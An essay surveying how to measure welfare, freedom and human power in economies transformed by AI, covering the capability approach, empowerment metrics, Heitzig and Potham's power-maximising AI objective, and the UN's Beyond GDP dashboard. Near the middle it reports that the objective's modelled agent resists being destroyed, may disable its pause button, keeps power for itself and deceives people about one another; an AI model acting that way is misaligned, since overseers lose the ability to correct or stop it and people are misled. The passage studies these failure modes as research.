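UNDP mainly argues that AI's effect on human development depends on people's choices. It recommends using AI to complement workers instead of replacing them, directing innovation towards socially useful ends, and investing in education and healthcare. It also proposes new benchmarks that would assess AI models by their contribution to human development, alongside existing performance tests. As one example, it reports that demand for radiologists is as high as ever, although ten years earlier they had seemed likely to lose their jobs to AI.

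The argument for complementing workers depends on people always doing some things better than machines. One of UNDP's examples is framing problems, which it judged in early 2025 to be beyond AI. If AI systems learn to do these things too, employers will have less reason to choose the version of AI that keeps workers involved. The competitive pressures that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes are another reason to doubt the argument. UNDP is right that the outcome isn't fixed, but a society needs some control over its environment, in Nussbaum's sense, before it can choose a different one.

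### What designers assume about users

Ratti and Graves use the approach on a much smaller scale, to evaluate individual AI tools. They redefine AI ethics as the study of how these tools affect Nussbaum's central capabilities. To keep this from becoming one more vague principle, they ask which conversion factors the designers assumed users already had.

They illustrate this with an algorithm that American health systems used to identify patients who needed extra care. It predicted patients' health risks from how much had been spent on their healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The designers had assumed that everyone had access to healthcare. Spending is a reasonable sign of need among people who can get care, but it is low among those who can't, however ill they are.

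Ratti and Graves then describe how a company could audit a tool before releasing it. In their imagined case, the tool selects patients with diabetes to receive healthy meals at home. The developers document how they built it, and software flags each place where they relied on a conversion factor. Ethicists or social scientists examine those places and discuss changes with the developers. They might notice that the meals are useless to someone without a freezer or a microwave, and that the developers left out scanned paper records because they were hard to process, when many came from clinics in deprived areas.

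The procedure is more specific than most proposals in AI ethics, but Ratti and Graves do not report trying it on a real product. It also depends on the company's willingness to act on the results. It works best for tools that fail some of their users. An AI companion might do what its designers intended for every user and still leave the whole town with fewer people to talk to, and an audit of one product would be unlikely to reveal that.

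### Can anyone observe options that people don't take?

The main objection to the capability approach is that economists can observe what people do but not what they could have done. Each of the replies below works for only some capabilities.

Sen replies that some options are so valuable that nearly everyone takes them. People who can avoid an early death usually do, so life expectancy measures an achievement but is also a good indicator of freedom. It can rank countries very differently from income. In 1984 South Africa's national income per head was $2,340, about seven times that of China or Sri Lanka, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 69 in China and 70 in Sri Lanka.

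This reply is convincing for survival and for most cases of hunger. It doesn't help with options that many people reasonably decline, such as going to university or standing for office. Election turnout, for example, may be low because people can't vote or because they are content to let others decide. AI seems especially likely to affect practical reason and political control, which are mostly options of this kind.

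Sen also suggested describing functionings in more detail. "Not eating when food is available" and "not eating when there is none" then become different functionings, and a researcher can usually tell them apart from the person's circumstances. Similarly, a diary survey could distinguish evenings people spent with a chatbot after turning down an invitation from evenings they spent with one because nobody called. Schokkaert finds this more promising for empirical work than describing whole sets of options. But he points out that it requires a good account of how people come to choose, which almost no study had when he was writing in the late 2000s. Mathematicians and economists have also tried to measure sets of options directly, with mixed results.

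Researchers can also ask people directly what they are able to do. Schokkaert describes work by the economist Paul Anand and colleagues, who found that ordinary household surveys already include some questions of this kind, such as whether people have transport when they need it. Anand's team then developed a questionnaire with more than 60 indicators of capability, which became the basis for national surveys in Britain and Argentina. The answers are subjective, so they share the weakness of ICECAP-A. They are probably more reliable about concrete matters, such as whether a person can get to a hospital, than about whether she could make new friends.

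Some abilities can be tested, which matters more as people hand over tasks to AI. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes a capability as combining "internal formation with external possibility". A doctor who has relied on AI to read scans for five years may still have the right to read them herself, but may have lost the skill. Her daily work wouldn't show this, and she might not know it. Her hospital could find out by giving her some scans to read without AI.

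The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that looking only at people's options discards information about how they actually live. Two people with the same options may end up in very different situations, and Schokkaert considers it harsh to hold them entirely responsible for that, since people often decide poorly. Suppose everyone in a town could spend the evening with friends, but they all stay in with AI companions designed to be hard to leave. An economist who looked only at their options would see no change, but one who also counted how often they saw each other would.

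## Can people's range of options be calculated directly?

An economist with a full list of what each person could do wouldn't have to rely on surveys or on what people have done, but she would still need a way to turn the list into a number. Economists have tried to derive such a method from basic principles, and AI researchers have recently done the same while looking for something that AI agents could safely maximise.

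### Counting options

The simplest method is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions has to use it:

- Any set with only one option gives the same freedom as any other set with only one option.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

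Suppose the options are jobs. By the first condition, someone who can only be a nurse is as free as someone who can only be a driver. Adding "teacher" to both sets keeps them equal, so nurse-or-teacher gives as much freedom as driver-or-teacher. Likewise, driver-or-teacher gives as much freedom as driver-or-cook, so any two pairs of jobs are equal. Repeating the argument shows that all sets of the same size are equal. The second and third conditions together mean that every extra option adds freedom, so only the number of options matters. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive".

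Sen objected that a count ignores whether the options are worth having. Three jobs that a woman considers bad, awful and gruesome would count as giving her as much freedom as three that she considers good, terrific and wonderful. The count also ignores how similar the options are. A new bus route adds a lot for someone who could only walk before, but very little for someone who already had a bus along the same road. This makes the third condition doubtful too.

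Many economic options can't be counted, because people can buy any quantity of petrol or electricity and so have infinitely many possible purchases at any income. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) examined this case in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* and found that different sets of axioms lead to different types of measure.

### Empowerment as information

Computer scientists have a related measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states of the world that follow. Engineers use channel capacity for the most information a noisy telephone line can carry. Here the person's action is the message, and the later state is what comes out at the other end. For an action a and a later state s′,

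E = max I(a; s′) = max [H(s′) − H(s′ | a)]

H(s′) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(s′ | a) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could assign probabilities to her actions.

Suppose a woman can go through any of four doors, each leading to a different room. If she picks a door at random, an observer needs two yes-or-no questions to learn which room she will enter, so H(s′) is 2 bits. Knowing which door she picked removes all the uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If somebody locks two doors, her empowerment falls to 1 bit, and with only one door it is zero. In general, k distinguishable outcomes that she can reach with certainty give log₂ k bits.

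Empowerment improves on a plain count of actions because it treats two doors into the same room as one option and gives less weight to unreliable options. If someone can choose between doors to two different rooms but ends up in the wrong room 10 per cent of the time, their empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. But when outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can reach. Sen's objection therefore still applies, because four rooms they would hate to enter give them 2 bits.

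Empowerment is hard to estimate even in small artificial worlds. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimated it for AI agents, not people, in a simple grid and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The estimates differed from direct calculation by 0.7 to 28 per cent, and describing the situations in ordinary language made them noticeably less accurate, especially in the puzzle. A language model given the full definition and the data produced inflated scores because it tended to mistake a variety of outcomes for control over them.

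### From reachable states to reachable goals

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham think empowerment leaves out what makes power valuable, the ability to attain goals. They proposed a replacement in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Both papers describe a "robot", meaning any AI agent, that tries to increase the power of the people around it.

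The robot starts with a set of possible goals rather than trying to work out what anyone actually wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. Each goal is a set of states of the world that someone might like to bring about. The robot also has a model of how a person with each goal would act, including her habits and mistakes. The 2026 version then has four steps.

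The robot first calculates C(g), the chance that the person would reach goal g if she were pursuing it, given how the robot and everyone else behave. It multiplies this chance by a factor γ for each time step she needs to reach the goal. If γ is 0.99, a goal she is sure to reach in two steps counts as about 0.98.

It then combines all the goals into one person's power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

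Heitzig and Potham favour setting ζ to 2, which penalises uncertainty. Ignoring delay, a person who can choose freely among four goals has a power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as her empowerment. If she can only choose which of two coins to toss, and each coin has two outcomes that the other doesn't, she can reach any given outcome with a chance of one half. Her power is then log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because an observer who saw the outcome could tell which coin she had tossed.

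Squaring the chances also gives extra weight to goals she is already likely to reach, a judgement that not everyone would share. Two goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 contribute 0.82 to the sum, while two goals at 0.5 each contribute only 0.5. A robot that maximised her power could therefore gain more by making an easy goal certain than by giving her a chance at a nearly hopeless one.

The third step combines the power of everyone alive at the time:

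P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more weight to those with the least power. With ξ at 1, two people who each have four options give P = −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1 bit. If one has 1,000 options and the other has only one, P is −log₂(1/1,000 + 1), or roughly zero, even though their individual bits add up to about ten, compared with four for the first pair.

Finally, the robot looks ahead:

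L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here t is the present, the sum runs over later times u, and E is the average over possible futures. γ_r determines how much the robot discounts later power. The settings η and ρ penalise power that is very uneven over time or very uncertain. The 2025 paper uses the same ingredients without the last logarithm and without ρ. If ρ is 1 and both papers measure the chance of reaching each goal in the same way, their formulas rank situations identically.

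Under "soft maximisation", the robot chooses actions with a higher L more often, but does not always choose the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because the formula almost certainly leaves out something important about power, and an agent that fully maximised it could seriously damage whatever is left out.

### What the agents did

The only trained agents in these two papers operated in a small gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of squares. A locked door blocked a simulated human, who couldn't open it. The robot was given every open square as a possible goal for the human, but not the human's actual goal. In the 2025 experiment, it first learned how the human would move towards each possible goal, and then learned its own behaviour from the power score alone. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

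This shows that a score based on options can produce useful help without any guess about what a person wants. The case was very easy, though, because opening the door made more squares reachable and harmed nobody. It also involved only one human, who was simulated.

For everything else, Heitzig and Potham rely on small mathematical models and informal reasoning. One result answers a common complaint about counting, that more options aren't always better. If people sometimes pick the wrong item, and do so more often from a longer menu, the best length is roughly

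k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how accurately the person chooses. With β and ζ both at 2, two options give her 0.63 bits of power, six give 1.09, and twenty give only 0.65. An agent that maximised empowerment would have offered as many as possible.

The robot would also check before obeying. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay carries a 1 per cent penalty. The 2026 version asks for confirmation once, which raises its score for her ability to get what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96. The 2025 version asked twice, because it didn't count the delay in the first round.

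Some of the other results are more worrying:

- The robot usually lets people pause it but stops them from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. If it is very useful to them, it may disable the pause button too.
- It withholds a pill that would put someone in a permanent coma unless she is extremely unlikely to take it. In one worked case the chance has to be below one in a million.
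- It can gain more power than it gives away. In one example, it opens boxes of switches, hands over the few that people can read, and keeps the rest.
- It may mislead people about one another.

The last result matters most for a welfare standard. In the example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one does, the other is certain to succeed and the cooperator's chance is 1/3. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. Someone who expects the other to refuse does better by cooperating, so the robot can get both to cooperate, and thereby raise their power, by making each falsely believe that the other won't. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, but it would have to come from outside the power score, which rises as a result of the deception.

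### Putting autonomy into the first welfare theorem

Economists could also keep the usual theory of markets and count people's options among the goods they hold. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the first welfare theorem in this way. Each person i has ordinary goods xᵢ and autonomy rights rᵢ, and lives under institutions s, which cover matters such as legal liability and the rules on manipulation. Welfare is a function of all three:

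Wᵢ(xᵢ, rᵢ, s)

Some rights have a price, and law or custom assigns or protects the rest. For example, a person might pay extra for an assistant that doesn't rank products by commission, while the law guarantees her right to cancel it. Before trading starts, somebody must also decide which AI systems, if any, have welfare of their own.

The proof follows the traditional one. If another bundle of goods and rights would make someone better off, it must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it. A change that benefited some people and harmed nobody would therefore cost more in total, at current prices, than what people have now. But when firms maximise profits at those prices, nothing else the economy could produce is worth more, so no such change is possible.

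The proof's conditions are hard to meet. Prices or rules must cover every right that affects welfare, as well as the quality and origin of everything people trade. Nobody may influence another person's beliefs or preferences unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. This last condition rules out the earlier example, in which a seller spends 12 to persuade a buyer to pay 20.

Perrier suggests that a charge on manipulation could restore the result. To set the charge, a regulator would need to know how much worse off the manipulation left the buyer, and couldn't infer this from the buyer's choices after being manipulated. The theorem shows where a separate welfare measure is necessary but doesn't supply one.

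An AI agent that shops for someone creates another gap, because it may pursue something slightly different from her welfare. If its objective never differs from her welfare by more than 3 units for anything she can afford, its choice can leave her at most 6 units worse off than the best purchase would, because it might overrate a poor purchase by 3 and underrate the best one by 3. Applying this bound requires measuring both her welfare and the agent's objective on the same scale.

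Perrier compares only outcomes under the same institutions. Suppose AI companies persuade a legislature to abolish the right to cancel an assistant. The economy may be efficient given the law at the time, both before and after the change, and the theorem can't be used to show that the change made anyone worse off. Perrier notes that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be inferior under another. *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about institutions that change in this way. Perrier's proposed extension would give each person an individual price for institutions, but to set these prices someone would have to find out what people are willing to pay for their own laws.

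The theorem also assumes that people choose whatever maximises their autonomy-conditioned welfare. It requires, for example, that a man who gives up control over his feed for a cheaper subscription has judged correctly that the saving is worth it. The Facebook trials give reason to doubt that people judge such things accurately, even over a few weeks. Someone who has become less able to think critically about his own plans may also sell what remains of that ability for too little. If he does, the market isn't evidence that he is better off, no matter how many autonomy rights it prices.

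### From a gridworld to a country

No one has calculated any of these formulas for a real economy. To calculate the power score, statisticians would need a model of the country, a list of possible goals, and an estimate of each person's chance of reaching each goal. A model with only 30 yes-or-no facts about each of a million people would have 2 to the power of 30 million possible states.

Heitzig and Potham hope to do this with neural networks, random samples of goals, and cruder categories for people and situations. They also call for tests with real people and independent attempts to break the method. They warn that training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world, so that the robot would act as if people had options they lack. A government would therefore need to make its own estimates rather than accept a score from the system it is judging.

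The formula for P also gives strange results in large populations. With ξ at 1, if one person goes from two options to one and so loses her last choice, no gain to a single other person who has two options can offset the loss, but two such people each going to more than four options can. For her loss to outweigh any gains to 60 million people who start with two options, ξ would have to be about 26, and the score would then depend almost entirely on whoever has the fewest options.

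Population growth also lowers P. A group of two people with four options each has a P of 1 bit, while a group of four such people has a P of zero, even though nobody has lost any options. Using an average instead of a sum would fix this, but it would violate the 2026 paper's axiom that adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.

A more modest version looks feasible. Statisticians could choose some concrete goals and measure how often people who try to reach them succeed. Suppose the chances are 0.9 for seeing a doctor within a week, 0.6 for finding a new job within three months and 0.8 for meeting a friend this week. Ignoring delay, the score is log₂(0.81 + 0.36 + 0.64), or 0.86 bits. If AI makes the doctor's appointment certain but the chance of meeting a friend falls to 0.7, the score rises to 0.89. But the people who try to find a job are likely to be those with the best prospects,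 so their success rate would overstate everyone else's chances.

### Who decides which options count?

In that example, someone has to decide that seeing a doctor and seeing a friend count as one goal each. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list is open to manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. A woman who can see her friends or buy a pair of shoes has two goals and 1 bit of power. If she loses her friends and the shop adds three new colours, she has four goals and 2 bits.

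One option is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But whoever chooses how much detail the model includes then decides which differences count. If the model distinguishes shoes by colour but doesn't distinguish one friend from another, a shoe shop will still count as giving people more options than a group of friends does.

The calculation could also give more weight to goals that people are likely to have. The 2026 paper describes a range from an agent that knows nothing about people's goals to an assistant that learns and acts on them. Moving towards the assistant would stop unwanted shoes from counting for much, but it would also bring back the preference standard and its vulnerability to manufactured preferences.

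In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), the economist James Foster had found a similar range in the older work on freedom of choice, from methods that use no preferences to those that use one or several. Methods without preferences simply count the options. Using one preference gives the ranking of ordinary consumer theory, which gives no value to options a person doesn't choose. Using several allows an option to matter because the person might come to want it. In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (1993), Foster showed that several preferences can produce a ranking even when they strongly disagree.

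This approach is probably the most promising answer to Sen, because it can leave out options that nobody would want while still counting some that a person doesn't want now. A woman who is content with her AI companion would count as losing freedom if she could no longer make friends, as long as the list includes the preferences of someone who wants friends. But somebody has to choose which preferences go on the list.

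Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing possible goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. If people stop writing about friendship because they have stopped looking for it, future models may include it less often among those goals, and the score would eventually stop reflecting its loss. A list of goals fixed before AI companions became common would avoid this problem, but it would leave out any good things people have learned to want since then, as they once learned to want novels.

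## Can an economy be judged by a list of things that are good for people?

Anyone who calculates people's power from a list of goals has to decide which goals belong on it. Objective-list theorists openly make a similar decision about welfare by asking what is good for people whether or not they want it. By their standard, an AI company that creates new wants doesn't raise anyone's welfare unless it also gives people something on the list.

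Much of this view's appeal comes from cases of strange desires. *The Elements of Well-Being* mentions someone who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake, and getting the mud doesn't seem to do them any good. Counting only well-informed desires doesn't remove such cases. Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that some people will accept that this is the best life for her. Readers who can't accept it probably already think that some things are worth having and others aren't.

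### What goes on the list

Other philosophers have proposed fuller lists than Parfit's:

- John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.
- James Griffin, in *Well-Being*, lists accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relations, and the things a person needs to live as a human agent, such as autonomy and liberty.
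- Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

Nussbaum's ten capabilities look similar, but they are things a government should make possible for its citizens, who may decline them.

Fletcher separates two questions that philosophers often conflate: which things are good for people, and why they are good. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. A list of goods is like the commandments, while the preference standard is like the theory. It explains that something is good for you because you want it, but it doesn't identify any goods until someone finds out what you want.

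Hedonism is a list with one item, pleasure. Fletcher gives the example of an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. A hedonist has to hold that pleasure would still be good for him, even though he wants to avoid it. Anyone who rejects lists because they disregard what people want should therefore reject hedonism too.

Some philosophers try to explain their lists. Perfectionists hold that the items are good because they develop human nature, and others appeal to basic needs. An explanation would help with new cases. If friendship is good because it exercises certain human capacities, one can ask whether talking to an AI companion exercises them too. Someone whose list just says "friendship" must first decide whether the companion is a friend. Fletcher leaves the exact nature of his six goods to further work.

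### Are the lists arbitrary?

Critics complain that list theorists can't justify including one item and leaving out another. Fletcher replies that every theory of welfare rests on some unexplained claim. Hedonists have little to say about why pleasure is good for people, as do desire theorists about why it is good for people to get what they want.

He also describes how to test a list by imagining two people whose lives contain equal amounts of everything on it, and then giving one of them something extra, such as knowledge. If that person now seems better off, knowledge may belong on the list. The same comparison can check an item already on the list, by giving one person more of it and asking whether the two still seem equally well off. Fletcher regards the results as evidence, not proof. He leaves knowledge off his own list because he suspects it isn't a separate good. He argues that when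 knowing something benefits people, they have achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge as well would count the benefit twice.

This answers the charge that lists are more arbitrary than their rivals. It helps an economist less, because thoughtful people still end up with different lists. Fletcher didn't apply his tests to autonomy or freedom, which Griffin includes in his list. Suppose AI systems made most of people's decisions for them and left them happy, accomplished and surrounded by friends. Whether these people had lost anything might depend on whether autonomy or freedom belongs on the list.

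### Can something be good for people who don't care about it?

The philosopher Peter Railton thought it "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that a thing could benefit people without engaging them at all. Fletcher agrees that some lists have this fault. If the only good on a list were doing certain kinds of work, people who loathed their jobs could count as living very well.

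His own six goods avoid this because each partly consists of a favourable attitude. People can't have friends without caring about them, or achieve something without having aimed at it.

That solves half of the problem. On Fletcher's list, nobody counts as well off because of things they don't care about, but people can still count as badly off for lacking things they don't want. A man who has lost interest in other people, and is content with an AI companion that isn't a real friend, has a worse life on this view. This is mostly an advantage for judging an AI-shaped economy, because his loss still counts after he has stopped wanting friends. But he may well object to someone else deciding that he needs them.

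The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers one reply to the charge of élitism, which is that a theory can be both élitist and true. Fletcher adds that even if something would be good for someone, it doesn't follow that anyone may force it on them.

Hybrid theories, such as the combination Parfit suggested, meet Railton's objection more directly, because on these theories something is good for a person only if it is on the list and the person wants or enjoys it. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* names Robert Adams, Shelly Kagan and Susan Wolf as later defenders of such views. A hybrid theory also handles Parfit's drug case easily, because no list includes another dose, so satisfying the addict's desire for one adds nothing to the addict's well-being.

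Hybrids are less reliable when people come to want less. Suppose a woman values her vote until an AI-curated feed persuades her that politics is pointless. On a hybrid view, she loses something when she stops caring, because the vote is no longer good for her. If the government then abolishes elections, she loses nothing more. If a list counts political freedom as good for her whether or not she wants it, abolishing elections still harms her.

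### The UN's 31 indicators

*Counting What Counts*, published in May 2026 by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, is the nearest thing to an official list for the whole world. The Secretary-General appointed the group's 14 members after governments asked for a small set of indicators to complement GDP. The group proposed a four-part dashboard.

| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
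| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Young people not in education, employment or training; trust in other people |

Seven of the 31 rely on people's feelings or opinions: life satisfaction, loneliness, feeling safe when walking alone after dark, having felt discriminated against or harassed, satisfaction with public services, trust in other people, and confidence in the civil service. The other 24 concern events, conditions or resources, although some, such as violence by a partner, also depend on honest survey answers.

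Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect some of the data, but large gaps remain. Only 26 per cent of countries produce figures on feeling safe after dark, and 18 per cent on satisfaction with public services. For life satisfaction and loneliness, the group relies on Gallup, a private polling company that surveys more than 140 countries a year. Several indicators appear two to four years late. In early 2026, the latest figures on trust and on confidence in the civil service were from 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so a government could not have used them to track the effects of AI since then.

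A government can adopt this dashboard without believing in an objective list. A hedonist can support it because illness and loneliness make people feel bad, and so can someone who holds the preference standard, because nearly everybody wants clean water and an income. The group itself often defends an item by its effects. For instance, it points out that people without enough money can't plan ahead or take a full part in society.

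The dashboard would also make an odd list of what is good for a person. It includes the country's stock of buildings and machinery, which helps produce good things later, and biodiversity, which the group values partly for its own sake. Of Fletcher's six goods, happiness and friendship roughly correspond to the dashboard's measures of life satisfaction and loneliness, but achievement, self-respect and virtue have no counterpart.

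### What governments have done with it

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP asked governments to set up national versions of the dashboard by 2027, present them every year, and use them when approving budgets. It also asked the UN to report annually on all countries from 2027. These deadlines haven't passed, so it is too early to judge whether the proposal has succeeded.

There is some evidence that governments still judge economies by GDP. The Australian outlet The Point observed that a week after the report came out, Australia's treasurer, Jim Chalmers, gave a budget speech that treated GDP growth as the sign of a healthy economy. The speech shows what governments were used to doing, but so soon after publication it's hardly a response to the report. *Beyond GDP*, a Center for Global Development post connected with the group's co-chair Nora Lustig, says GDP is still "the number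 governments watch most closely".

The group concedes that earlier alternatives to GDP had little political influence. It thinks such measures last when governments use them routinely, as Italy has done in budget planning and the Netherlands in reports to parliament. GDP has the advantage of being published every quarter as a single number.

### Which indicators would show a loss of human influence?

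None of the 31 indicators measures how much influence people have over the economy, though a few would change if people lost it in certain ways.

Labour underutilisation, the most obvious measure, covers people who want work or more hours and can't get them. It would rise if AI replaced workers who then looked for other jobs, but fall again if they stopped wanting to work. The figure for young people outside education, employment and training doesn't depend on whether they want a job, but it would leave out those who stayed at university because there was nothing to do afterwards.

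The wealth share of the richest 1 per cent would rise if a few people came to own most AI companies, but it wouldn't change if millions of savers owned the companies through pension funds while AI systems made all the decisions. Household income could even go up if the government taxed the companies and shared out the money.

The indicators also leave out political influence. The group warns that concentrated wealth limits the voice of ordinary people, but its human rights indicators cover discrimination and partner violence, and its institutional indicators measure satisfaction with services and confidence in officials. Citizens could rate an efficient AI-run administration highly even if they had no way to change it.

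This gap exists partly because the group designed its dashboard to measure only outcomes. It therefore left out "enablers", things that help to produce well-being, and it counts inclusive governance as one of them. But if autonomy is itself part of a good life, as Griffin thinks, control over one's circumstances is also an outcome. Adding labour's share of national income, which *Gradual Disempowerment* uses to describe people's economic role, would fill a little of the gap. A measure of whether voters can still change policy would fill more of it, but would be much harder to agree on.

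### How weights reverse a ranking

When some indicators on a dashboard improve and others get worse, someone has to decide how much each one matters before we can tell whether a country is better off overall. In the invented example below, an AI boom makes a country richer and lonelier. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns combine them using different weights for income and company.

| | Income | Company | Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 |
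|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2035 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

With equal weights, the country has made progress, but with enough extra weight on company, it has gone backwards. The two years tie when income has a weight of 0.4. The verdict is the same under any weights only if one year is at least as good as the other on every dimension.

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP describes four ways of choosing weights.

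**Equal weights** are easy to explain, and the HDI uses them, but the group calls them essentially arbitrary. The ranking they produce also depends on how each score is scaled. Suppose that statisticians measure income from zero and double the income needed for a full score of 1. The two income scores fall to 0.3 and 0.45. With weights still equal, 2025 now scores 0.50 and 2035 scores 0.475, so the ranking reverses.

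**Data-driven weights** come from patterns in the figures. One technique, principal components analysis, favours indicators that vary together. If income, schooling and health rise and fall together across countries while loneliness varies independently, loneliness may get almost no weight, however bad it is to be lonely. Another technique gives more weight to a problem the fewer people have it. In a simple version, the weight is the share of people who don't have the problem, before rescaling. If loneliness spread from 10 to 50 per cent of the population, its weight would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The group objects that all such methods contain hidden value judgements.

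Expert weights come from specialists, policymakers or public consultations. They make the value judgements visible, but the results depend on how the organisers frame the questions and whom they invite. In AI governance, many of the relevant experts work for the companies being assessed.

**Preference-based weights** come from data about the population. Researchers can ask people what they would trade for better health, or infer it from their choices. They can also estimate how strongly each dimension is associated with life satisfaction. If a rise of 0.1 in the companionship score is associated with twice as large a rise in satisfaction as the same rise in the income score, companionship gets twice the weight.

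This last method has the best claim to respect people's own judgement, but it brings back the problem that the list was supposed to solve. Suppose a survey in 2025 finds that people give company a weight of 0.7, and that by 2035 they have grown used to AI companions and give it only 0.5. The country's score over those ten years falls from 0.67 to 0.62 with the 2025 weights, but rises from 0.65 to 0.70 with the 2035 weights. An index with up-to-date weights would record this as progress even though people had become lonelier, because the economy had also led them to care less about company.

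Estimating weights from life satisfaction doesn't avoid this problem. People who no longer expect company may be just as satisfied without it, and its estimated weight would then shrink. Keeping the 2025 weights forever has the same drawback as fixing a list of goals in advance, because it would ignore any good reasons people later had to reconsider.

### Why the group chose no headline number

The group's members wanted a number that governments could publish alongside GDP, but after long discussions they couldn't agree on one. They didn't explain in detail what divided them, but they stressed that no way of combining the dimensions is universally accepted and that different assumptions can produce very different results.

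They described two possibilities. The first adjusts household income for inequality, raising it in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in the rest. To illustrate, suppose the adjustment multiplies income by

(1 − G) / (1 − G₀)

where G is the country's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, and G₀ is the reference level. If G₀ is 0.36, a country with a Gini coefficient of 0.36 and an average income of $30,000 keeps its $30,000. An AI boom then raises average income to $36,000 and the coefficient to 0.50. Adjusted income is 36,000 × 0.50/0.64, or about $28,100, so growth of 20 per cent has become a loss of 6 per cent.

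Someone who worried less about inequality might multiply income by the square root of the same fraction. Adjusted income would then be about $31,800, a gain. Even an index with two ingredients requires a judgement about how bad inequality is.

The second possibility extends the first by reducing the scores of countries that do badly on health, the environment or other dimensions. The group wanted the size of each reduction to reflect people's preferences. Researchers have estimated suitable weights for life expectancy, but not yet for some of the other dimensions. If they manage to estimate those too, the index will be open to the problem of shifting preferences just described. The group suggested that the UN might set up a scientific committee to continue the work.

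### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study, a survey led by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities, uses a list with roughly equal weights. The researchers recruited more than 200,000 people in over 20 countries and planned to survey them every year for five years, with Gallup collecting the data. The flourishing score averages people's answers, each on a scale from 0 to 10, to questions about happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial security.

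In the first results, published in 2025, young adults scored lower on average than older adults, though not in every country. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, a very different order from a ranking by GDP per head.

The study's topics resemble an objective list, but the data are people's own ratings, including ratings of their own character. The gap between Indonesia and Japan may therefore partly reflect differences in how people use the rating scale. The first interviews took place mostly in 2023, before AI agents were common, so the study may be most useful as a record of how people were doing before then.

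### Flourishing Value Theory

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply this kind of thinking to advanced AI. Keyun Ruan, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, proposes Flourishing Value Theory for economies in which AI can do most valuable mental work. In this theory, a system's value is the lasting difference it makes to people's capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The assessment covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and takes account of who gains and who loses.

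The theory combines a list with capabilities and includes a defence against manufactured preferences. Ruan counts people's agency as part of value, so they must be able to refuse a system, leave it and change their minds about what they want. The more a system can influence its users' preferences, the less its popularity counts as evidence that it benefits them.

Ruan addresses the weighting problem by restricting trade-offs. Evaluators report every dimension separately and use a single score only for a particular decision, with the weights disclosed. Ruan also includes floors for basic flourishing, agency, fair distribution and the environment, and a gain elsewhere can't make up for falling below one. In the earlier example, a floor of 0.6 for company would rule out the 2035 economy whatever the weights, but a floor of 0.45 would allow it. Floors protect people from the worst trade-offs,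 but the ranking can still depend on where someone sets them.

Ruan illustrates the theory with two imaginary firms that use identical AI systems to halve the human hours needed for each unit of output. One dismisses workers quickly and passes most of the gains to shareholders. The other retrains people, shortens their working hours and gives them a share of the profits. The firms would rank about equally on ordinary measures of productivity and profit, but the second can rank higher under Ruan's theory. The example explains the theory well but doesn't test it, since Ruan decided in advance how each firm's workers would fare.

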